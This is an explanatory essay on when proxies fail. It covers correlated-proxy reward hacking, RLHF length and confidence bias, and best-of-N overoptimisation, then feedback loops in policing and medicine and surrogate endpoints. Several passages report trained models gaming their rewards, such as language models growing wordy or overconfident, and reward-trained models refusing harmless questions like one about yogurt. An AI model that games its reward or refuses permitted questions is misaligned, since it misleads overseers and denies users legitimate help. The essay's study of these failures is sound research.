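A reasonable proxy is hard to define if a score can do well on ordinary outputs but fail on the ones that maximise it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition that relies on a base policy, such as typical human behaviour or a language model before RLHF. A proxy reward is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is greater than zero, across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.

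Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The term doesn't cover a policy that improves less than hoped, or the failure of a measure that was never related to the goal. Adding tricks to the example lowers the correlation between score and value from 0.71 to 0.67. A policy that always produced tricks would have the highest possible score but an average value of −2, compared with about zero for the base policy. The score is therefore a correlated proxy that can be hacked.

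In a more realistic case, a traffic simulator put a few self-driving cars on a motorway with human drivers. The true goal was to shorten everyone's journey, and the cars were trained to raise average speed, a sensible proxy because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. They learned to block the slip roads, which let traffic already on the motorway move freely but kept the cars waiting behind the blockage from ever getting on.

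Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves, which a few lines of algebra can explain. Let a be the proxy reward and b the true reward, each measured from its average under the base policy and in units of its standard deviation there. Then

a = rb + √(1 − r²) × e

where e is the part of the proxy that has no correlation with the true reward under the base policy, scaled to have a variance of 1. A new policy can raise the average of e by at most √χ², where χ² is the divergence from the discussion of success conditioning. The rest of the gain in the proxy must come from the true reward, so

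gain in b ≥ (gain in a − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The limit applies only if the base policy sometimes does everything that the new policy does. It makes no assumption about tails or independence.

In a constructed example, a developer picks the highest-scoring of N candidates, using normally distributed scores that have a correlation of 0.71 with true value. The divergence is then N²/(2N − 1) − 1. Choosing the best of 4 guarantees a gain of at least 0.32 standard deviations in true value. The guaranteed gain shrinks to 0.11 for the best of 10 and disappears at the best of 13. If the errors are independent and normal, the real gains are 0.73 for the best of 4 and 1.09 for the best of 10, and they keep growing as N increases. A developer who knows only the correlation can therefore count on a benefit from mild selection but not from strong selection.

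The formula suggests reducing the proxy reward by a penalty based on χ² divergence. Russo, in analysing success conditioning, applies this divergence to the actions in each situation, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues apply it to how often each combination of situation and action occurs overall. The distinction matters when small changes add up. In a simulator of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time took actions close to the base policy's but left patients with very different blood glucose levels.

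The table shows the median true reward over five runs in four of their tests. Higher numbers are better, so −1 is better than −2.

| Test | Base policy | Trained on the proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
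| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every policy trained without a penalty ended up much worse than the base policy, while training on the same flawed proxies with a penalty usually led to an improvement. The advantage of χ² is clear for insulin, but for the language model it is smaller than the variation between runs. The language model's "true" reward was only the score of a larger reward model, which the researchers found could be hacked too. The table uses the best penalty strength for each method, but a developer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know which strength was best.

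### Length, confidence and needless refusals

Length is the best-known feature that language models exploit. Longer answers often contain more of what a reader needs, so length correlates with success when people choose between answers. Singhal and colleagues (2024), among others, found that learned rewards rose with length and that language models trained on them became wordier. Adding words without adding information raises the score but doesn't help the reader.

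An obvious response is to penalise length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this when training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and repeated the training four times at each setting.

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that it had to answer in its own words. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change, so RLHF alone didn't cause these effects.

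Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Length, confidence and flattery correlate with quality and with one another, so making one less rewarding can lead the model to use another. That explanation fits the rise in confidence, but some of the fall in accuracy might come from the model having less room to work out an answer. The experiment covers only one small language model and one reward model, so we don't know how often a length penalty has this effect.

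A benchmark of fixed answers can't detect the substitution. The researchers prove that a correction that worked, one that shifted the problem to another feature, and one that went too far can look identical on such a benchmark, even to someone who knows the true reward of every answer in it. They differ only in the answers the model writes after training on the corrected reward, which the benchmark doesn't contain. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

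A reward model can also favour refusing to answer. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that models trained mainly to be harmless on a common harmlessness dataset refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a separate reward model penalised them. This did not happen with a second dataset, whose questions really were harmful. Refusing is a good answer to a dangerous question, so a reward model can learn to score refusals highly even when the question is harmless.

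Causal reward models, such as the one in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026), are meant to ignore features like length.

### Where the gain turns into loss

Imperfect scores can still be useful to developers. In the example with tricks, choosing the highest-scoring of 10 or even 100 outputs was far better than choosing at random. The language model in the study of correlated proxies also improved when a penalty kept it near its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton likewise found that training on the reward model helps until the language model has moved too far from the original.

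Huang and colleagues work out what sets the turning point for best-of-N. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most a constant times

C × log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε

As N grows, the first part falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer, and the second part rises because the sample is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates. The two balance when N is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), ignoring the logarithm. Cutting the typical error ε to an eighth would therefore let a developer choose from about four times as many answers.

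This is an upper limit, so a particular reward model could do better, but the researchers also constructed cases in which regret grows with √N. In their tests of several language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward model's score kept rising.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) takes a more favourable view of best-of-N. Huang and colleagues had concluded that best-of-N can fall short of the best possible result even with an ideal N, and had proposed a more complicated method based on χ². Sriraman and Block point out that, in practice, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better or needed fewer samples. They argue that the earlier analysis measured the wrong thing, and that win rate is a more natural measure because reward models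 learn from comparisons between answers. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats one from the original model.

They measure a reward model's error in the same way, by how often it misjudges which of two ordinary answers is better. They prove that best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate if this error is small and N is well chosen. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking.

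Win rate suits a chat service whose users mostly care which answer is better. It is less suitable when some bad answers are much worse than others, because a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one each count as one loss. A method could have an excellent win rate and still give a seriously harmful answer once in every thousand.

The turning point depends heavily on how rare the misleading outputs are. If they made up one output in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the best number of outputs to choose from would rise from about 70 to about 500, and the average true value at that point would rise from 1.4 to 1.9. The turning point also depends on how bad the misleading outputs are and how much there is still to gain from ordinary ones.

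A developer can't find the turning point by watching the score, because the score rises both before and after it. Huang and colleagues add that the turning point can differ from one question to the next. A hundred candidate answers might be too few for a hard maths problem but too many for an open question on which the reward model is prone to giving bad answers high scores.

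## What changes once the model's own decisions enter the record?

Developers usually retrain a model as new data arrive. By then people have acted on its forecasts, so the new data partly reflect the model. Retraining on such data can go wrong in two ways for the firm that favours club members.

Suppose the firm hires only members. Of its next 1,000 hires, 620 succeed, as the model forecast, but every row of the new record describes a member. If a new training course raises the success rate of non-members from 38% to 70%, the firm should prefer them, but its data won't show the improvement. The labels are selective, as they were when judges jailed some defendants, but here the firm selected people by following its own model.

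Bad luck can have the same effect. Suppose non-members are as good as members, with a success rate of 62%, and the firm tries ten of them. There is a 13% chance that four or fewer will succeed. If the firm then gives up on non-members, it will never discover its mistake. If it had overrated them, it would have hired more and soon found out.

If applicants learn what the firm prefers and everyone joins the club, only 50% of members succeed, as in the first section, and membership no longer predicts success. Retraining corrects the forecast, but the firm has lost a clue that used to help it choose.

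### Applicants who respond to a score

Researchers call the study of such responses strategic classification. In its standard form, an institution announces a model and people then change their features to get a better result. Suppose a bank's model adds θ to an applicant's risk score for each open credit line. An applicant with x credit lines can change the number to x′, but this takes trouble, which we can write as (x′ − x)²/(2k). The applicant wants to minimise

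θx′ + (x′ − x)²/(2k)

which is lowest at x′ = x − kθ. If θ is 0.5 and k is 2, every applicant closes one credit line. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, used this rule to simulate a bank that keeps retraining its model. The borrowers' data were real, but their responses came from the formula, which assumes that closing a credit line doesn't affect whether anyone repays.

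Everyone moves by the same amount, so the applicants stay in the same order and the bank could adjust its cut-off. The club is a harder case because the people who still have to join are mostly unskilled, and once they join, the difference that the model relied on disappears.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic responses as one case of performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the outcomes it is meant to predict. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that their framework assumes the data respond smoothly when the model changes, instead of relying on a theory of what people want.

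Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. Performative risk is the model's average error on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is judged on the data it would itself bring about. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that this one brings about, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

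A constructed lending example, adapted from one in the paper, shows the difference. A lender has two equally large groups of borrowers. At equal interest rates, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default. But the lender charges more to people with a higher predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. If it forecasts 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second, their actual default rates are

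0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ

A model trained on data from before the lender used forecasts has θ = 0.2. Each round of retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. The average squared error, accounting for how outcomes respond to the forecasts, is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3.

| Model | Forecast for the riskier group | Their actual default rate | Average squared error |
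|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old record | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, although the lender caused 5 of the 75 percentage points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the more general point that a predictor can shape outcomes and still be computationally indistinguishable from them.

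The optimal model exaggerates the risk. It has the lowest error because its interest rates make both groups more predictable. "Optimal" here refers only to accuracy. Half of all borrowers default in every row, so a lender that wanted fewer defaults would gain nothing by switching models.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

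ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and γ is the least curvature of the loss, which keeps the best model from moving far when the data shift slightly. Each round shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. In the lending example, it shrinks to a fifth.

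Retraining may never settle without such conditions. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app gives it at least a 50% chance of a traffic jam, and jam it otherwise. No forecast is then stable. A high forecast keeps the road clear, so the retrained app forecasts 0%. Drivers return and the road jams, so the next forecast is 100%.

Retraining can also settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a formula for a case in which the only stable model is the worst one. In a made-up example that fits the formula, a bus company chooses a level of service θ between 0 and 1, passenger demand z settles at 0.8θ, and profit is θz − θ²/2.

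With full service, demand is 0.8 and profit is 0.3. An analyst who treats demand as fixed at 0.8 will calculate that cutting service to 0.8 would raise profit to 0.32. After the cut, demand falls to 0.64 and profit to 0.19. The analyst then recommends cutting service to 0.64, and so on. Since ε is 0.8 and γ/β is 1, the process meets the condition for convergence, and it converges to running no buses and earning nothing.

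Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how sharply the loss can change with the data. This is reassuring when the response is weak, but for the bus company the limit is 1.6, which is no help when service can only range from 0 to 1. The 2026 review *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes later versions of retraining, including one that adds a penalty to prevent large jumps between rounds. That wouldn't save the buses, because retraining would reach the same outcome more slowly. The company would have to estimate how demand responds to service and plan for that response.

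### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing is the best-known example of a suspected feedback loop. Officers record more crime where they patrol, and a model trained on those records can then send them back to the same places.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used an algorithm published by PredPol, a crime-forecasting company, to look for drug crime. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, although estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was similar across the city. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on real police records, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

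This first result shows that the algorithm reproduced a bias in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac simulated the year 2011 and assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime took place in the areas it was already targeting.

The Markup (2021), a news organisation, points out that the study didn't use PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent reviews are rare because vendors refuse to release their data. The health survey also shows where drug users live, which may not be where they use drugs. Lum replies in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That seems right, but the result depends on the assumed 20%, which nobody measured.

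Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for an area. Every day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. When the rates differ at all, even 10% against 11%, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Officers find more crime there per visit, and each discovery makes further visits more likely.

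"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. Suppose the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and the rates are 10% and 11%. If both colours grew at their average rates, the second area's share of patrols would reach 60% after about 14,000 recorded crimes and 90% only after more than three trillion. So although the theorem proves that the process never corrects itself, it doesn't show that a real city would come close to the extreme.

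Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more between areas and when the model discards old data sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas, giving each recorded crime a 1% chance of being dropped every round to imitate PredPol's limited use of old data. The busier area had 56.7% of the two areas' estimated drug crime, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting all the patrols.

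Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where officers are. If reports and discoveries count equally, and both follow the true crime rates, the researchers' formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols in the long run, only 3 percentage points too many. But residents of some areas may call the police less often. In a separate simulation with PredPol's own model, the forecasts remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

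The researchers also found a correction. If officers go to one area 90% of the time and to the other 10%, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the true crime rates. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it wouldn't remove bias in whom they choose to stop.

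### Treatments that make a forecast come true

A doctor may withhold treatment from a patient because a model predicts a poor outcome, and the patient may then do badly for lack of treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients in this way while its AUC stays the same or rises.

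In one example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It uses a model to predict how long each patient will live, and treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

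Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without it.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival overall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| After, only forecasts above 60% treated | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

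A tenth of all patients die sooner than they otherwise would have, but the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would consider this a success.

The actual forecasts do become wrong, because the model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 30% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, doctors either treated everyone as before or changed treatment only where it had no effect on outcomes. Poor calibration after introduction can therefore be a sign that the model changed outcomes, for better or worse. If the hospital retrains the model, the new version correctly predicts 30%, so the calibration error disappears, but the hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy. The retrained model is performatively stable, and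 patients are still worse off than before the hospital used any model.

A useful model can look like a failure for the same reason. Suppose that, without treatment, 40% of high-risk patients and 10% of an equally large low-risk group would have a heart attack. The hospital starts giving the high-risk group a drug that cuts their rate to 15%. Heart attacks fall by half overall, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups have become more alike. Someone might withdraw the model because of that drop.

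The proofs assume a single two-valued feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The researchers also ran numerical experiments, in which harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. They used no patient data, so their work shows that the problem can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often it does.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. If this rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse. ECMO may also improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital wouldn't find out.

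The lack of evidence is a problem even when the forecast was correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases where the decision changed only how the predicted outcome came about. For example, if doctors stop treating a patient who would have died anyway, they can't learn from the death whether they were right to stop.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This could help if some doctors had continued treatment despite a poor forecast. If none had, the training data would contain no outcomes for patients who were given that forecast and still treated, so there would be nothing to weight more heavily.

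### Finding feedback by adding noise

A model's forecasts for the same case today and tomorrow are usually similar even without feedback, so a correlation between them is weak evidence that the first influenced the second. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014), Wager, Chamandy and colleagues propose adding a small random number to each forecast before anyone acts on it. Because these numbers are unrelated to anything else about the cases, they can help predict the model's next forecasts only if the earlier forecasts affected events.

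The researchers' example is a search engine that features pages its model considers newsworthy. Featured pages get more clicks, and the model treats clicks as a sign of newsworthiness. Suppose that raising a page's score by 1 today raises its score tomorrow by 0.2. Regressing tomorrow's scores on today's random numbers estimates this 0.2, with a standard error of about

spread of tomorrow's scores ÷ (spread of the added noise × √n)

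where n is the number of pages and spread means standard deviation. If tomorrow's scores have a spread of 1 and the noise a spread of 0.1, the standard error is 0.03 with 100,000 pages, so the feedback is easy to detect. With 1,000 pages it is 0.32, and the feedback is invisible. Taking today's original score into account helps a great deal. If it explains 90% of the variation in tomorrow's scores, the standard error with 1,000 pages falls to 0.1.

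The method doesn't require anyone to guess how the feedback happens, which is useful in a large system where many models use one another's outputs. Wager and colleagues tested it on about 100,000 old records from a real search engine, using half to fit the model and half to test for feedback. They had added artificial feedback to the records, and the method recovered its approximate shape. Because the feedback was artificial, the result is not evidence that the live search engine had a feedback loop.

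A test that adds a small amount of noise to the forecasts can miss feedback that works through a cut-off. In the radiotherapy example, the forecasts are 70% and 50% and the cut-off is 60%. Noise with a spread of one percentage point would almost never change anyone's treatment, so the test would find no feedback even as patients died for lack of radiotherapy. Larger noise would reveal the effect by changing some patients' treatment at random, which a hospital should do only in an approved trial.

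### Evidence from systems in use

None of these studies measured a complete feedback loop in a deployed system. Like the earlier work on policing, the work from 2025 and 2026 consists of theory, simulation and argument, so it can't establish how common or strong such loops are.

Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches, may be a case of a company distorting its own data. It overestimated flu cases from 2011 to 2014. According to Lum and Isaac, many people blame changes to Google's recommendation systems, which had begun to suggest flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. But those suggestions came from a different system, so the flu estimates were not changing the searches they were based on.

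The evidence is better for the first half of the loop, in which a model changes decisions. Liu and colleagues report that the number of people in jail awaiting trial in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment. Such a large fall would change whose behaviour the courts can observe, although the algorithm's effect is hard to separate from that of wider reforms. To establish the second half, researchers would have to show that the altered records changed a later model's forecasts.

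Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

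## When can a measure of success stand in for success?

People often have to judge a treatment before they can see its final outcome. It may take years to learn whether a cancer drug lengthens lives, so researchers may look at whether tumours stop growing. Medical researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate outcome. Whether it is a good proxy for the target outcome depends on what happens to the target outcome when a treatment changes the surrogate.

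### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats would save lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. The patients first tried the study drugs while a recorder monitored their hearts. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators then randomly assigned this group to an active drug or a placebo.

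After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs in the trial, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported final counts of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

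The drugs had already suppressed the extra heartbeats, the proxy for success, in every patient who entered the main trial, so a failure to suppress them can't easily explain the result. The proxy also predicted survival, since patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. But patients whose heartbeat responds to a drug don't necessarily benefit when the drug changes it.

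CAST covered a narrow group of patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have often extended the trial's findings to heart conditions it didn't study.

### The Prentice criterion

Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions:

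1. The treatment affects T.
2. The treatment affects S.
3. T depends on S.
4. Among patients with the same S, T doesn't depend on the treatment.

The last condition is often called the Prentice criterion, and in symbols it is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Suppose that in CAST, fewer extra beats went with fewer deaths. If patients with the same number of extra beats had also had the same risk of death with or without a drug, suppressing the beats would have lowered mortality. It didn't, so the drugs can't have met this condition.

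The criterion requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's whole effect, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A surrogate that meets it for one treatment can fail it for another. Checking it for a new drug requires data on the true outcome, and researchers who have those data no longer need the surrogate.

### How a treatment can improve the proxy and do harm

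In a surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the proxy, and a better proxy is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) distinguishes three ways this can happen. The treatment may do harm other than through the proxy, something else may affect both the proxy and the outcome, or the treatment may improve the proxy in people whose outcomes don't depend on it.

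In a made-up example, half of 1,000 untreated patients have regular heartbeats. Within a year, 2% of the patients with regular heartbeats die, compared with 6% of those with irregular heartbeats. A drug raises the share with regular heartbeats to 90%. If the two death rates stayed the same, overall mortality would fall from 4% to 2.4%. The table compares this forecast with what would happen in each of VanderWeele's cases.

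| | Regular heartbeats | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 4.0% |
| Forecast from the proxy | 90% | 2.4% |
| The drug also adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk | 90% | 7.4% |
| Heart damage causes both irregular beats and deaths, and the drug adds 1 point to everyone's risk | 90% | 5.0% |
| The drug steadies harmless irregularities but causes dangerous ones | 90% | 6.0% |

In the last row, 900 of the patients have a 2% risk of death whether or not their heartbeat is irregular. For the other 100, an irregular heartbeat raises the risk from 2% to 42%. Without treatment, half of each group has an irregular heartbeat, which gives the death rates of 2% for patients with a regular heartbeat and 6% for those with an irregular one. The drug gives all 900 a regular heartbeat and all 100 an irregular one, so 60 people die instead of 40. A regular heartbeat never hurts anyone in this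 example, and the drug affects survival only through the heartbeat.

All three drugs fail the Prentice criterion, but a researcher who measured only heartbeats would rate them equally highly. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) shows that several formal definitions of a surrogate also allow the paradox. When the investigators published the final results of CAST, nobody could say which mechanism was at work.

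### Combining several early outcomes

One proxy may miss a side effect that another picks up. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several early outcomes into a surrogate index, which is the long-term outcome that past records would lead us to expect. With Y for the long-term outcome, S for the early outcomes and X for people's features at the start,

index = E(Y | S, X) in the past records

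The researcher calculates the index for everyone in a new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average index minus the control group's.

This works under three assumptions. The experiment must assign treatment at random, or at least in a way unrelated to people's prospects once we account for X. Among people with the same S and X, treatment must make no further difference to Y, which is the Prentice criterion applied to all the early outcomes together. The relationship between early and long-term outcomes must be the same in the past records as in the experiment.

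For a constructed example, suppose a job-training programme wants to raise employment after five years, but has data for only the first six months.

| After six months | Employed after five years, past records | Share of control group | Share of training group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job or certificate | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Certificate only | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Job only | 60% | 30% | 25% |
| Job and certificate | 75% | 10% | 25% |

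The average index is 44.5% for the control group and 50.8% for the training group, so the estimated effect is about 6 percentage points. But perhaps people in the old records earned certificates through persistence, while the new programme gives them out for attendance. If the extra certificates don't predict success, and people with and without jobs do as well as their counterparts in the control group, the true effect is only about 3 points.

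Random assignment can't reveal this error, so the researcher would have to wait for the five-year results or test the index on older experiments that already have them.

### Correlation across people and across treatments

Proxies are often chosen because people who score well on them tend to do well later. But to judge a treatment by a proxy, we need to know whether treatments that improve the proxy more also improve the outcome more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls this trial-level surrogacy. Each trial supplies one pair of numbers, the effect on the proxy and the effect on the true outcome.

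Checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack cancer, show how poorly a treatment's effect on a proxy can predict its effect on the outcome that matters. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a guide in the medical journal JAMA, reports a correlation of 0.42 between the drugs' effects on survival without the cancer growing and their effects on overall survival. The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.81, so the true correlation could be close to zero or quite strong. The guide suggests that the proxy misses some of the drugs' longer-term benefits. Relying on this proxy could lead researchers to reject a drug that saves lives.

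Technology companies have far more experiments to learn from. Netflix runs thousands a year, showing different versions of its service to random groups of users. It cares about long-term results such as whether subscribers stay, but short-term measures such as engagement respond faster and are less noisy. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) gives clickbait as an example of a bad proxy. Highly engaged users are more likely to stay subscribed, but tricking people into clicking gives them no reason to stay.

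### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

The obvious way to choose a proxy, adding up the measured retention gains from past experiments as if every version that raised the proxy had been launched, can pick the wrong one. If one group in an experiment happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its clicks and its retention will look better, even if the new version did nothing. Such chance differences between groups make the measured effects on clicks and retention move together.

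Chou and colleagues work out the size of this error for effects and errors that follow normal distributions centred on zero. If a company launches whenever the measured effect on the proxy is positive, the average true gain per experiment is

0.4 × covariance of the true effects / √(variance of the measured effects on the proxy)

The naive calculation adds the covariance of the chance errors to the top of this fraction. Suppose the true effects and the chance errors each have a variance of 1 for two proxies, clicks and hours watched.

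| | Clicks | Hours watched |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects with those on retention | 0 | 0.5 |
| Covariance of chance errors with those on retention | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| True average gain in retention | 0 | 0.14 |
| Gain by the naive calculation | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The naive calculation selects clicks, which are useless here. Adding more experiments of the same size would only make this wrong result look more certain. Larger experiments would help, but even a big company has a limited number of users.

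The researchers solve this by splitting the users in each experiment into several parts. They use all but one part to decide which version to launch, measure retention in the part they left out, and repeat this for each part. Chance differences among the users who informed the decision don't carry over to the users left out, so the expected gain from clicks falls to zero. The estimate for hours watched is very slightly low, because each decision uses fewer users than the company has.

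Chou and colleagues estimated from 123 past Netflix experiments that a new decision rule would have increased the total gain in the company's main long-term metric by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule. That estimate could change if the company starts testing different kinds of features. The method would be of little use to an organisation with only a few past experiments.

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

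Without running experiments, a developer can check a model against outcomes it isn't supposed to predict. Psychologists call this checking for discriminant validity. A depression questionnaire, for example, should not mainly measure anxiety. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for this. The test keeps all the cases and compares how well the model predicts different outcomes, whereas matching papers by author and subfield, as in the citation study, removes some unwanted cues from the comparison.

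The developer names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades and passing the bar exam, and an unacceptable one, such as race. The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the unacceptable outcome at least as well as the acceptable ones. With several acceptable outcomes, the test has four steps:

1. Use some held-back cases to convert the model's scores into calibrated probabilities, separately for each outcome.
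2. Calculate the error for each person and outcome in the remaining cases.
3. Rank the outcomes for each person, with 1 for the smallest error, and average the ranks of the unacceptable outcome.
4. Shuffle the errors among the outcomes within each person many times, to see how often chance alone gives an average rank this high.

If chance rarely does, the model passes. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

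Coston applied the test to a model that used admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would get above-median first-year grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three acceptable outcomes for 45.7% of students, but failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91%. A version trained to hide race also failed.

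The result for race is less informative than it looks, because 93% of the students were white. After calibration, a model whose scores were pure noise would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median first-year grades. With the logarithmic error, each white student would have an error of 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades. Race would have an average rank well below the 2.5 expected under the null hypothesis, so even this useless model would fail. Coston calibrates each outcome separately to keep base rates from distorting the comparison, but an outcome that is nearly the same for everyone still has a lower error after calibration.

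Other results in the paper support this. Training the model to hide race reduced the correlation between scores and race from 0.39 to 0.10, but the test's p-value was still close to 1. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, which is better evidence against it because AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. Coston's worry about that model therefore seems justified, but the test could be improved by measuring how much the model beats a constant forecast for each outcome.

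The second application tested COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, on data from Broward County, Florida. The acceptable outcome was rearrest within two years, and the test did not show that the score predicted this better than it predicted being under 25 or being Black. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 threshold. For age, it was close to 1, though an uneven split may again have mattered, since only a third of the highest-scoring tenth of defendants were under 25. The AUCs were 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

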